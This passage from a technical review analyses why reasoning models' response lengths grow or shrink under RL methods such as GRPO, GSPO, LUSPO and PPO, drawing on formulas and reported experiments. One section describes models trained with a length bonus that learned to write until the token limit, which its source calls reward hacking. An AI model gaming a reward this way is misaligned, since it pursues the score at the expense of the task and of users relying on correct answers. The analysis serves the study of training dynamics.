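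This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The paper doesn't report how many correct and wrong responses were clipped, which would test it. Its list of settings has only one pair of clipping limits. If GRPO had the same limits, its clipping was also unusual, because 0.2% is extremely tight for the ratio of a single token, which varies much more than an average over a whole response. Besides correctness, the reward included 0.5 for following the required format and a penalty that reached 0.3 for responses at the maximum length.

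The proposed remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss in GSPO by the length of the response. This cancels the factor $1/|o_i|$ in the gradient and leaves the ratio, the clipping limits and the division by the standard deviation as they were. The models trained with LUSPO wrote much longer responses on the validation set and did better on AIME 2024:

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
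|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division therefore lengthened responses with LUSPO but had the opposite effect with Dr. GRPO. Clipping can reconcile these results. When wrong answers contribute fully to the update, the division makes them grow, and removing it stops that growth. When clipping removes many wrong answers from the update, the division mainly shortens correct answers, and removing it stops the shortening. But this does not fully explain why LUSPO's responses grew. In the example with 100- and 300-token answers, the average length would stay the same if only correct answers contributed and all had equal weight. Growth requires another factor, such as long responses succeeding more often.

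The paper also argues that the length bias matters little in GRPO itself, because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each step. This fits the cancellation in the worked example, and it makes dividing by length a doubtful explanation for why responses grew under GRPO in the paper's own comparison. GRPO's loss alone doesn't imply another of the paper's claims, that high accuracy makes responses shorter and low accuracy makes them longer. In the earlier example, the effects on correct and wrong answers cancelled even though only one answer in sixteen was correct.

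The data affected response length as much as the loss did. In the vision-language runs mentioned earlier, both of which used GSPO, responses collapsed on visual questions alone but grew on a mix of visual and mathematics problems. The paper's explanation is that the mathematics problems require more complex reasoning, so longer answers are more likely to earn the reward. The loss still influenced length in both settings. On the mixed data, LUSPO's responses were longer than GSPO's, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 45.9%, compared with 43.6% for GSPO.

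### Two biases and Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues argue that both common ways of averaging the loss are biased. They call the problem with token-level averaging "sign-length coupling". If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the objective is proportional to

$$
\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(L_c\,\bar\delta_c-L_w\,\bar\delta_w\right),
$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens, $L_c$ and $L_w$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and $\bar\delta_c$ and $\bar\delta_w$ are the average token terms in each set before multiplying by the advantage. If half the responses are correct and average 500 tokens while the wrong ones average 1,000, the wrong responses have twice the total weight.

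Averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses removes $L_c$ and $L_w$ from this expression. It also gives every response the same total weight, so each token of a long response counts for less. Huang and colleagues call this "sequence equal-weighting bias", and it is the effect that Liu and colleagues described.

Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses and then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses:

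$$
J_{\text{BA}}=\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}
$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token, and $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of tokens in correct and wrong responses. Short and long wrong responses get the same penalty per token, as under token-level averaging. The correct responses as a group have the same total weight as the wrong ones, as in the original GRPO.

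Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, changing only the averaging rule. The two standard rules differed in average accuracy on six benchmarks by at most 1.3 percentage points at the peak and 2.7 at the end of training. Balanced Aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings.

They expect token-level averaging to do better when response lengths vary widely, and averaging within each response to do better when wrong responses are much longer than correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's response lengths varied more than Qwen3-1.7B's, and its wrong and correct responses were closer in length. Token-level averaging gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the higher peak accuracy on both training sets, as expected, but averaging within each response gave Qwen3-1.7B the higher peak on only one. Two models and differences of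 this size are not enough to establish the pattern.

Huang and colleagues also plot the training loss. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B it drifted well above zero under token-level averaging and stayed close to zero under the other two rules, which they take as evidence of a skewed update and of a more stable one. But much of this difference is arithmetic. Before the policy has moved, every ratio is 1, and the loss under token-level averaging is

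$$
-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,|o_i| .
$$

With eight correct responses of 500 tokens and eight wrong ones of 1,000, the loss equals 0.33. Under the other two rules, the lengths cancel and the advantages add up to zero, so the loss starts at zero regardless of how well training is going.

The drift is more useful as a measurement of length. The expression above is the negative covariance of length and advantage, divided by the average length. Advantages sum to zero within each problem, so differences in length between easy and hard problems don't affect it. A loss that stays above zero therefore means that, on balance, wrong responses were longer than correct responses to the same problem. This helps show whether the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B merely reflected difficulty, which the pooled averages left open. By the covariance rule, token-level averaging should then shorten this model's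 responses, though the accuracy comparison doesn't test this. Truncation may account for part of the gap, since the limit was only 2,048 tokens and a response cut off there usually counts as wrong.

### Following the reward without changing length

A biased rule may still point the update in the right direction. Schwab shows that if all correct responses to a problem share one weight and all wrong responses share another, the expected update is the true gradient of the reward multiplied by a positive number. Because probabilities add up to one, making correct responses more likely is the same change as making wrong ones less likely. Giving one side more weight therefore changes the size of the step but not its direction.

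Token-level averaging and Balanced Aggregation both meet this condition, apart from small effects of estimating the averages from a finite group. So on a single problem, sign-length coupling doesn't cause the first update from a batch to go in the wrong direction. Any advantage of Balanced Aggregation must come from less noise in small groups, clipping in later updates, or a different balance between problems.

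Balanced Aggregation doesn't prevent growth either. Putting its weights into the covariance rule gives

$$
\Delta\mathbb{E}[L]\approx\eta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\mathbb{E}[L]\;\frac{L_c-L_w}{L_c\,L_w},
$$

where $p$ is the share of correct responses. Length still rises when correct responses are longer than wrong ones and falls when they are shorter, exactly as under token-level averaging.

Dividing each response's loss by its own length, however, gives unequal weights to equally correct responses. That can turn the update away from the reward gradient, and in extreme cases against it. In Schwab's earlier example, a short success was 100 times shorter than the other outcomes, and the ordinary gradient step lowered accuracy. Schwab shows that, with the same probabilities, the step lowers accuracy only if the short success is more than about 33 times shorter. With a smaller ratio, the update is still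 biased, but it raises accuracy.

Schwab also cites Ding and colleagues (2026), who ask more generally whether an update can follow the reward gradient and be neutral towards length at the same time. Their answer depends on the class of policy and on assumptions about which distributions the policy can represent. The covariance rule gives a simple version of the conflict. In its model, an update follows the gradient on a problem only if all correct responses share one weight and all wrong ones share another. The average length then changes whenever correct and wrong responses differ in average length, so weights chosen to hold it constant don't follow the gradient exactly. Giving every response the same total weight is neutral in a different sense, but it also departs from the gradient unless all correct responses have the same length and all wrong ones do too.

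In descriptions of Dr. GRPO and LUSPO, "unbiased" refers to the gradient and doesn't mean that response length will stay the same. Responses grew early in training under Dr. GRPO, and they grew faster under LUSPO than under GSPO. Schwab's result is that an update can depart from the exact gradient and still improve accuracy, so developers have some room to limit length.

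## Penalties for wrong answers and the difficulty of the problems

Length normalization can lengthen wrong answers only if the model gives some, and most come from hard problems. Fatemi and colleagues attribute longer responses to this difficulty. A model that trains on problems it can rarely solve receives mostly negative rewards. Each update lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer, including the end token, so the model becomes less likely to stop where it stopped before. Occasionally the extra text leads to a correct answer, which training then reinforces. On this account, responses grow first, and accuracy rises as a result. Once the model solves a problem at least some of the time, Fatemi and colleagues expect training to shorten responses instead.

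### The end-token argument

The penalty for a wrong answer applies to both the end token and every earlier token where the model could have stopped but continued. As with length normalization, its effect at a given point depends on both the wrong answers that ended there and those that continued.

Let $s$ be the probability of stopping at that point. Let $A_{\text{stop}}$ and $A_{\text{go}}$ be the average advantages of stopping and continuing there, including any weight from the loss. If stopping has its own logit $z$, the update changes it on average by

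$$
\Delta z=\eta\,s(1-s)\,(A_{\text{stop}}-A_{\text{go}}).
$$

Penalizing wrong answers lengthens responses only if the model is penalized more, on average, for stopping than for continuing from the same point, because equal penalties cancel. This difference can come from length normalization, from a higher success rate for longer attempts, or, in PPO, from the λ setting.

### How λ distributes the final reward

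PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which relies on the value model. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value model's prediction just before the policy chooses token $t$. The change in the prediction from one token to the next, plus any reward received, is

$$
\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),
$$

where $r_t$ is zero for every token but the last, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma=1$, the usual choice for language models, the advantage of token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, is

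$$
\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.
$$

When $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. When $\lambda$ is smaller, the final reward has weight $\lambda^l$ in the advantage of a token $l$ places before the end. At the common default of 0.95, this weight is about 0.36 at 20 tokens from the end, 0.006 at 100 and 0.00004 at 200. The final reward therefore contributes almost nothing directly to the advantages of tokens far from the end, which depend instead on changes in the value model's predictions. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the estimates less noisy, and it would introduce no bias if those predictions were exact.

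Early in training they may be far from exact. Suppose that every answer to a problem is wrong and earns −0.5, and that an untrained value model predicts 0 everywhere. An original calculation gives these advantages for the choice between stopping and continuing at one point in the text:

| Setting | Stop now | Continue, stop 20 tokens later | Continue, stop 200 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.18 | −0.00002 |
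| λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When λ is 1, the penalties cancel, but when λ is 0.95, nearly the whole penalty falls on stopping, so the model learns to continue. A positive reward with λ at 0.95 teaches the model to stop sooner, because only responses about to end receive much of the reward. This is the most convincing form of the end-token argument, and it works without length normalization.

The effect disappears once the value model has learned to predict −0.5 throughout the response to an unsolvable problem, because every $\delta_t$ and every advantage is then zero. Responses to unsolvable problems therefore keep growing only if the value model continues to predict returns that are too high. Fatemi and colleagues argue that it does, because a penalty on changes to the value model keeps its predictions between zero and the true return.

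### The PPO theorem and four unsolvable problems

Their theorem concerns the average loss of a response. Let $r$ be the final reward and $R=r-V(s_{T-1})$ the value model's error at the last token. Suppose that $R$ has the same sign as $r$ and that no earlier $\delta_t$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in size. For long responses, the PPO loss, averaged over the response's tokens, is then proportional to

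$$
-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)\ \text{if }\lambda<1,
\qquad
-R+O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon T}{2}\right)\ \text{if }\lambda=1.
$$

For a wrong answer, $R$ is negative and the loss is positive. If λ is below 1, this loss shrinks as the response gets longer. For a correct answer, the loss is negative and is lowest when the response is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when answers are wrong and short ones when they are right. If λ is 1, the main term no longer depends on length, but the possible error grows in proportion to it.

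They tested this by training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with PPO on four problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions. They chose problems that the model never solved even with extensive sampling, so the reward was always −0.5. Responses could be up to 20,000 tokens long. Response length rose as the loss fell, which they call direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth.

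With $R=-0.5$ and λ = 0.95, the main term of the average loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. This fall is not evidence that training makes responses longer, because the loss would fall in the same way if the prompt had asked the model to write more. Gradient descent cannot adjust the response length $T$ directly. It changes the probabilities of sampled tokens, and its effect on length depends on the difference in advantage between stopping and continuing, which the average loss does not measure. Comparing the advantages of end tokens with those of other tokens sampled at the same points would test the claim.

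No response ever earned more than another, so responses cannot have grown longer because longer ones succeeded more often. Truncation is also an unlikely cause, because a response without a boxed answer would have earned −1. Other possible causes include λ, the division by response length and errors in the value model. Repeating the run with λ = 1 might have helped distinguish between them. Fatemi and colleagues did train with λ = 1 on four OlympiadBench problems, but the value model's targets grew explosively from around step 100 even though the reward stayed at −0.5, so that run provides little evidence about length.

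If a model has only learned not to stop, it should also produce text that adds nothing. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on a range of open base models, found such text in some unstable runs, where responses repeated themselves until they reached the context limit. However, the study described the growth in most of its models as meaningful. Over 80 training iterations, DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and the model's performance more than tripled.

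### Why GRPO is different

Fatemi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for GRPO about a response that ends in the token $\tau$. With all earlier tokens held fixed, lowering $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ at that point reduces the loss if the response's advantage is negative, and raising it reduces the loss if the advantage is positive. The theorem is correct, but the same holds for every other token in the response, including those that continued the text, so it does not establish that responses grow on average.

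Another of their theorems compares two correct responses with the same advantage, of lengths $T_S<T_L$, that differ from the first token on. The gradient for the short response's first token is the larger of the two when

$$
\rho_S f_S>\frac{T_S}{T_L}\,\tilde\kappa\,\rho_L f_L .
$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, $f$ is the size of the gradient with respect to the logits, and $\tilde\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the network. If the two first tokens are equally likely and $\tilde\kappa$ is near 1, the short response gets the stronger push. The factor $T_S/T_L$ comes entirely from dividing by response length, so the effect is the bias that Liu and colleagues described and adds no evidence for the difficulty-based account.

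GRPO has no counterpart to the effect of λ, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage and so penalizes the end token no differently from the others. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the update depends entirely on the contrast between responses, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Negative advantages therefore don't outweigh positive ones on hard problems, however many answers are wrong.

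GRPO gives no reward signal on the hardest problems, where all responses in a group are wrong. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in DeepScaleR-40K and 27.1% in OpenThought-114K had both correct and wrong responses. The rest were too easy or too hard to provide a signal. A model trained with GRPO, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero was, can therefore learn to write longer responses from problems it sometimes solves, but not directly from those it never solves.

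Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge this. They ran GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems that the model could not solve. The reward stayed at zero, and responses soon fell below 80 tokens, though their plot's caption mentions only the minimum response length. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model caused the collapse because short responses incur less of it. But that penalty is lowest when the model matches the original, so it could not have started the drift on its own. Numerical noise may have started it. Problems that lengthened responses under PPO did not do so under GRPO.

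### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. For a group of eight, the advantages are:

| Correct responses | Correct, with division | Wrong, with division | Correct, without | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
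| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

GRPO penalizes each wrong answer less on problems where wrong answers are more common. When one response in eight is correct, the update strongly reinforces it and only mildly penalizes each of the seven wrong ones. The contrast is sharper when one response in 64 is correct, because that response gets an advantage of +7.94 and each wrong one gets −0.13.

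The extra weight can make responses grow when they would otherwise shrink. In an invented example, training uses two problems and gives all tokens equal weight. On the hard problem, one response in eight is correct, and correct responses are 300 tokens longer than wrong ones. On the medium problem, half are correct, and correct responses are 150 tokens shorter. By the covariance rule, without division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the contributions to length are proportional to 0.109 × 300 = 33 and 0.25 × (−150) = −37.5, so responses get shorter overall. With the division, they are 0.331 × 300 = 99 and 0.5 × (−150) = −75, so responses get longer. Removing the division could likewise explain some of the shortening that Liu and colleagues observed with Dr. GRPO.

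### Growth with λ = 1 and collapse with λ = 0.95

Two PPO experiments seem to contradict the theorem. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with λ = 1. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so no response received a negative reward. Length and reward increased together at every size, although the 32-billion-parameter model's length fluctuated.

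This shows that responses can grow without λ below 1 or negative rewards, but growth may still depend on penalties. With λ = 1, the advantage of each token is the final reward minus the value model's prediction, so the tokens of a wrong answer with reward 0 have a negative advantage whenever the value model predicted a reward above 0. The division by response length in the project's code could also have penalized stopping more than continuing. Responses may also have grown because longer attempts succeeded more often.

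The training data used by Hu and colleagues make it less likely that problems the models could not solve caused the growth in response length. They used a language model to estimate how often each problem could be solved, then removed those with a success rate of zero and those that were too easy, which left about 129,000. Some of these may still have been too hard for the smaller models, but the developers had deliberately excluded the kind of problem that the four-problem PPO run depended on.

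With λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled near 0.8. With λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. If the concentration of penalties on the last tokens were the main cause of growth, the lower setting should have produced longer responses, not erratic ones. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shortened responses, as expected, because later rewards count for less. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model let responses grow more and improved benchmark accuracy.

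Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found the opposite in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few dozen examples of long reasoning, then applied PPO with λ = 0.95. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The training problems came from past AIME competitions and other difficult sources, so most early answers were probably wrong. By the theorem, responses should have grown, but they shortened sharply as soon as training began. Accuracy on AIME ended at 5.6%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

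Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to the value model, which they had initialized from a reward model, as is common. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score, so its predictions rise as the response proceeds. These increases add up to a positive advantage that is largest for early tokens. They infer that the policy comes to prefer early tokens and so writes shorter responses.

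That inference leaves out a step, because stopping competes with continuing at the same position, not with tokens elsewhere. Rising predictions alone would make continuing look worthwhile. For stopping to win, the predictions near the end would also have to be lower than the actual reward. The remedy provides firmer evidence that the collapse depended on the value model. Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on responses from the fixed starting policy, using λ = 1, until its predictions were accurate. When they then trained the policy, the collapse no longer occurred, even though they still used λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages.

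This result is consistent with the theorem only because the theorem's assumptions are so strict. For a response of 10,000 tokens with $R=-0.5$, the theorem determines the sign of the loss only if the value model's prediction never changes by more than about 0.00005 from one token to the next. A reward model whose scores climb steadily through the response easily exceeds that limit. For real training runs with long responses, the theorem doesn't predict the direction of change unless we also know how the value model errs.

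The best setting of λ also differs between experiments. Fatemi and colleagues call λ below 1 critical for robust training, while Hu and colleagues found training more stable with λ at 1. Yuan and colleagues use 1 to train the value model but a smaller λ to compute the policy's advantages. In their comparison, AIME accuracy was 41.3% with a policy λ of 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. The experiments also differ in how the value model was initialized and in the number of problems, from four to tens of thousands. Either difference could change how well the value model predicts.

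### Training on only wrong or only correct answers

If penalties for wrong answers lengthen responses, then responses should grow when a model is trained only on wrong answers. Mu and colleagues tested this with GRPO on the two smaller R1-Distill models. They computed advantages from the full group as usual, then dropped either the correct or the wrong responses before the update. They cut off responses at 8,192 tokens during training.

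They did not report the lengths for this comparison, but they tested each model on AIME 2024 with token limits of 32,768 and 8,192. A large drop in accuracy under the lower limit suggests that many correct responses needed more than 8,192 tokens.

| Responses used in the update | 1.5B: long limit | 1.5B: short limit | 7B: long limit | 7B: short limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% | 39.3% |
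| Correct and wrong | 36.4% | 32.0% | 54.4% | 51.7% |
| Only wrong | 35.0% | 29.7% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| Only correct | 34.0% | 30.3% | 49.2% | 47.9% |

The models trained only on wrong answers lost more accuracy under the short limit than those trained only on correct ones, 5.3 points against 3.8 at the smaller size and 3.9 against 1.3 at the larger. This fits the idea that wrong-answer updates favour longer responses. But the models had lost 9.6 and 16.0 points under the same limit before training, so training on penalties alone apparently made successful responses shorter.

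The 8,192-token limit in training probably explains part of this. A truncated response has no end token, so penalizing it discourages continuing but not stopping. The model often ran past the limit, so many of the penalties must have fallen on truncated responses. Another reason is that, by the covariance rule, training on only correct or only wrong responses shortens the output if tokens are weighted equally and wrong responses are longer.

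Mu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model without length normalization. The drops on AIME were nearly the same as before, at 4.9 points for training on wrong answers and 3.7 for training on correct ones, so length normalization accounts for little of the difference between the two kinds of training.

These models also learned from wrong answers. In longer training, as the token limit rose from 8,192 to 24,576, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 40.2% on AIME 2024 when it learned only from wrong answers and 40.5% when it learned from both right and wrong ones. Setlur and colleagues' masking experiment on Countdown is still better evidence that updates from wrong answers can lengthen responses, because attempts and length levelled off without those updates. Their model started with much shorter responses and could check its work.

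### Changing the difficulty

Fatemi and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems while keeping the model and training method the same. They assembled three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model solved on average 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter on all three sets under both PPO and GRPO.

Responses shrank even on the hardest set, which is a problem for the simplest version of Fatemi and colleagues' account. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and at most −0.5 for a wrong one, the average reward at the start was about −0.26 or lower, and most updates came from wrong answers. Fatemi and colleagues see the shortening as support for their view, because all the problems were at least occasionally solvable. But then growth requires that the model almost never succeed, and failing most of the time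 is not enough. The covariance rule explains the shortening without giving the end token a special role, since the same model's wrong answers in *ShorterBetter* were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than its correct answers to the same problem.

Even this comparison changes more than difficulty. Neighbouring sets share two of their four problems, and the other two differ in subject as well as success rate. Four problems per set are too few to average out such differences. The confounding is worse in larger experiments. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the training data from the 7,500 MATH problems to 57,000 problems from several sources, both reward and length rose, but the new data were also more varied. The visual and mathematical datasets in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also differed in much more than difficulty.

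Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose training in two phases. The first uses challenging problems to improve the model's reasoning and probably lengthens its responses. The second aims to shorten them by using problems that the model sometimes solves. The researchers treated the R1-Distill models as having completed the first phase and trained them for fewer than 60 PPO steps on eight of the hardest MATH training problems.

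| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

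Average length over the four benchmarks fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM; it fell by 1 to 3 points on all three mathematics benchmarks. The gain on MMLU-STEM may partly reflect the reward for putting the answer in a box, since 40.6% is low for a model that solves 84% of MATH-500. Fatemi and colleagues selected checkpoints for short responses with reasonable accuracy, so the table shows a favourable point in each run.

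The result is useful because it shows that much of the text these models write contributes little to their accuracy, but it is weaker evidence for what causes lengthening. We would expect shorter responses from rewarding correctness in a model whose wrong answers are longer, from dividing by response length when most answers are correct, and from setting λ = 0.95 when rewards are positive. The experiment also leaves out the phase in which responses grow. Fatemi and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, which had no prior reinforcement learning, on four MATH problems and raised their accuracy substantially, but they did not report how length changed.

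Testing this account would require training copies of one base model on separate sets of problems that cover the same subjects and differ only in how often the base model solves them. It would also help to measure response length on easy problems outside the training set. The length inertia in *Ring-Zero*, which affected both easy and hard problems, could have come from a tendency to keep writing that the model learned on hard problems, or from a habit of checking.

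## Reward terms and length limits

A reward for correctness alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from on a problem that the model never solves. If the reward also depends on length, the responses in a group receive different rewards even when all of them are wrong, and the update makes the longer or the shorter ones more likely. Developers add such terms to encourage long reasoning or to save tokens. Format rewards and maximum lengths can also change response length, though developers usually introduce them for other reasons.

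### Paying for longer responses

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried several ways of lengthening a fine-tuned model's responses. One was a bonus for length, which right and wrong answers both received:

$$
R_i=\frac{L_i}{L_{\max}}+C_i,\qquad C_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if correct}\\ -1 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}
$$

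Here $L_i$ is the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. The bonus is at most 1, so a correct response always earns more than a wrong one. The bonus lengthened responses more than the other methods did, but accuracy fell, and fewer responses finished before the limit. Chen, Min and colleagues call this reward hacking, and conclude that longer responses are a consequence of better performance, not its cause.

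The formula can explain the unfinished responses. Suppose a response a quarter of the maximum length is correct with probability $q$. Its expected reward is $0.25+q-(1-q)=2q-0.75$. If a response that reaches the limit counts as wrong but keeps its length bonus, its reward is $1-1=0$. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by writing until the limit than by giving its answer if $q$ is below 37.5%.

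The bonus also dominates when the responses to a problem are all correct or all wrong. If four wrong responses have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, GRPO's normalization gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A bonus a hundred times smaller would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's scale.

The experiment shows that a reward can lengthen responses without improving them. It is weaker evidence that longer reasoning is useless, because many of the longer responses never reached an answer.

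Chen, Min and colleagues also kept the reward unchanged and trained only on questions whose correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. Responses grew longer, as the covariance rule predicts, but this again hurt accuracy. A bonus for reasoning words such as "wait" and "verify", capped at 20 occurrences, was the only method they tried that lengthened responses without clearly harming accuracy.

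A reward can also treat length differently in right and wrong answers. Yeo and colleagues proposed a cosine-shaped reward of this kind in 2025. For each kind of answer, the reward moves smoothly from a value $r_0$ at length zero to a value $r_{\max}$ at the maximum length:

$$
R(L)=r_{\max}+\frac{r_0-r_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)
$$

Because $r_0$ is the higher value for correct answers and the lower value for wrong ones, the reward falls with length when the answer is correct and rises with length when it is wrong. With made-up values of 1 and 0.5 for correct answers and −1 and −0.5 for wrong ones, the reward for a correct answer is 0.93 at a quarter of the maximum length and 0.57 at three quarters. The reward for a wrong answer is −0.93 and −0.57 at the same lengths.

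This reward deliberately makes correct answers shorter and wrong ones longer, which length normalization does as a side effect. It also works when every response to a problem gets the same correctness score, so the model learns to write more on problems it always fails and less on those it always solves.

### Format rewards and judged reasoning

A format reward doesn't depend on length, but it can shorten responses early in training. Suppose that half of a base model's responses ramble for 8,000 tokens without an answer in the required tags, and the other half finish properly in 500, for an average of 4,250. Rewarding the tags makes the rambling responses less likely, and once they have disappeared the average is 500. From then on every response earns the format reward, so the reward no longer affects the advantages, and later changes in length must have another cause. The Oat-Zero pilot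 study of 2025 similarly attributed the early drop in length to the format reward removing rambling, and later changes to other causes.

The same sequence can make later growth look larger than it is. If average response length falls from 4,250 tokens to 500 and then rises to 2,000, it has quadrupled from its lowest point but is still shorter than it was at the start.

When another model judges the reasoning, the pressure can go the other way. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about sound, music and speech. Besides rewarding the right answer and format, they had Gemini-3.1-Pro write criteria for each question and check which ones each response met. A longer response has more opportunities to meet a criterion, so they subtracted something for length:

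$$
R_i=R_i^{\text{outcome}}+\gamma R_i^{\text{rubric}}+\delta\left(1-\frac{|o_i|}{L}\right)
$$

$R_i^{\text{rubric}}$ is the weighted share of criteria that the response met, $|o_i|$ is the length of its reasoning, and $L$ is a reference length. In the main setting, with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.15$, meeting a criterion that carries a tenth of the rubric's weight adds 0.05 to the reward. Adding text to meet that criterion raises the total reward as long as the added text is shorter than a third of $L$.

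With this combination, Yu and colleagues say, reasoning settled at a stable length that avoided both collapse and unbounded growth. When the length penalty was weaker, the policy tended to write overlong reasoning. Accuracy on three audio benchmarks was highest at middle values of $\delta$:

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without rubrics or length penalty | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
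| Rubrics, δ = 0.10 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| Rubrics, δ = 0.15 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Rubrics, δ = 0.20 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% |

These differences are small. MMAU has 1,000 questions, so the gap between δ = 0.15 and δ = 0.20 is eight answers. The reward alone can give a model an incentive to write more, whether or not the task requires it, and this result is more useful for explaining length.

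DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward gave no such incentive, so the growth of its responses needs another explanation.

### What a maximum length does

Truncation acts like a length penalty even when the reward has no length term. In a hypothetical example, half of a model's responses to a problem need 6,000 tokens and are correct 50% of the time, and the other half need 10,000 tokens and are correct 60% of the time. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, correct responses are on average about 400 tokens longer than wrong ones, and training with equal token weights lengthens the output. With a limit of 8,000, all the longer responses are cut off and fail. Correct responses are then on average about 1,300 tokens shorter than wrong ones, and the same training shortens the output.

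The limit can have this effect even when it is well above the average length. In the example, it acts on the longest responses, and many responses can reach 8,000 tokens while the average is a few thousand.

One remedy is to mask truncated responses, leaving them out of training, because nobody knows whether they would have been right. Chen, Min and colleagues found that this had only a limited effect on length and, like most of their methods, came with lower accuracy and more unfinished responses. Masking removes the unfair penalty on good reasoning that ran out of room, but also the penalty on text that would never have ended.

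DAPO instead lowers the reward gradually as a response nears the limit. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write its penalty as

$$
S(\ell)=\begin{cases}
0 & \ell\le \ell_T-\ell_C\\[2pt]
\dfrac{\ell_T-\ell_C-\ell}{\ell_C} & \ell_T-\ell_C<\ell\le \ell_T\\[6pt]
-1 & \ell>\ell_T
\end{cases}
$$

where $\ell$ is the response length, $\ell_T$ the threshold and $\ell_C$ the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. With a threshold of 8,000 tokens and a zone of 2,000, a response of 6,000 tokens loses nothing and one of 7,000 loses 0.5. If a correct answer earns 1, its total reward falls from 1 to 0 over the last 2,000 tokens, which gives the model a reason to finish well before the cut-off.

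The penalty is zero below 6,000 tokens, so it neither causes nor prevents growth from a few hundred tokens to a few thousand. In the penalty zone above that length, it shortens responses, including wrong ones. If a problem has no correct responses, the penalty could be the only training signal, unless the system discards all-wrong groups before computing advantages.

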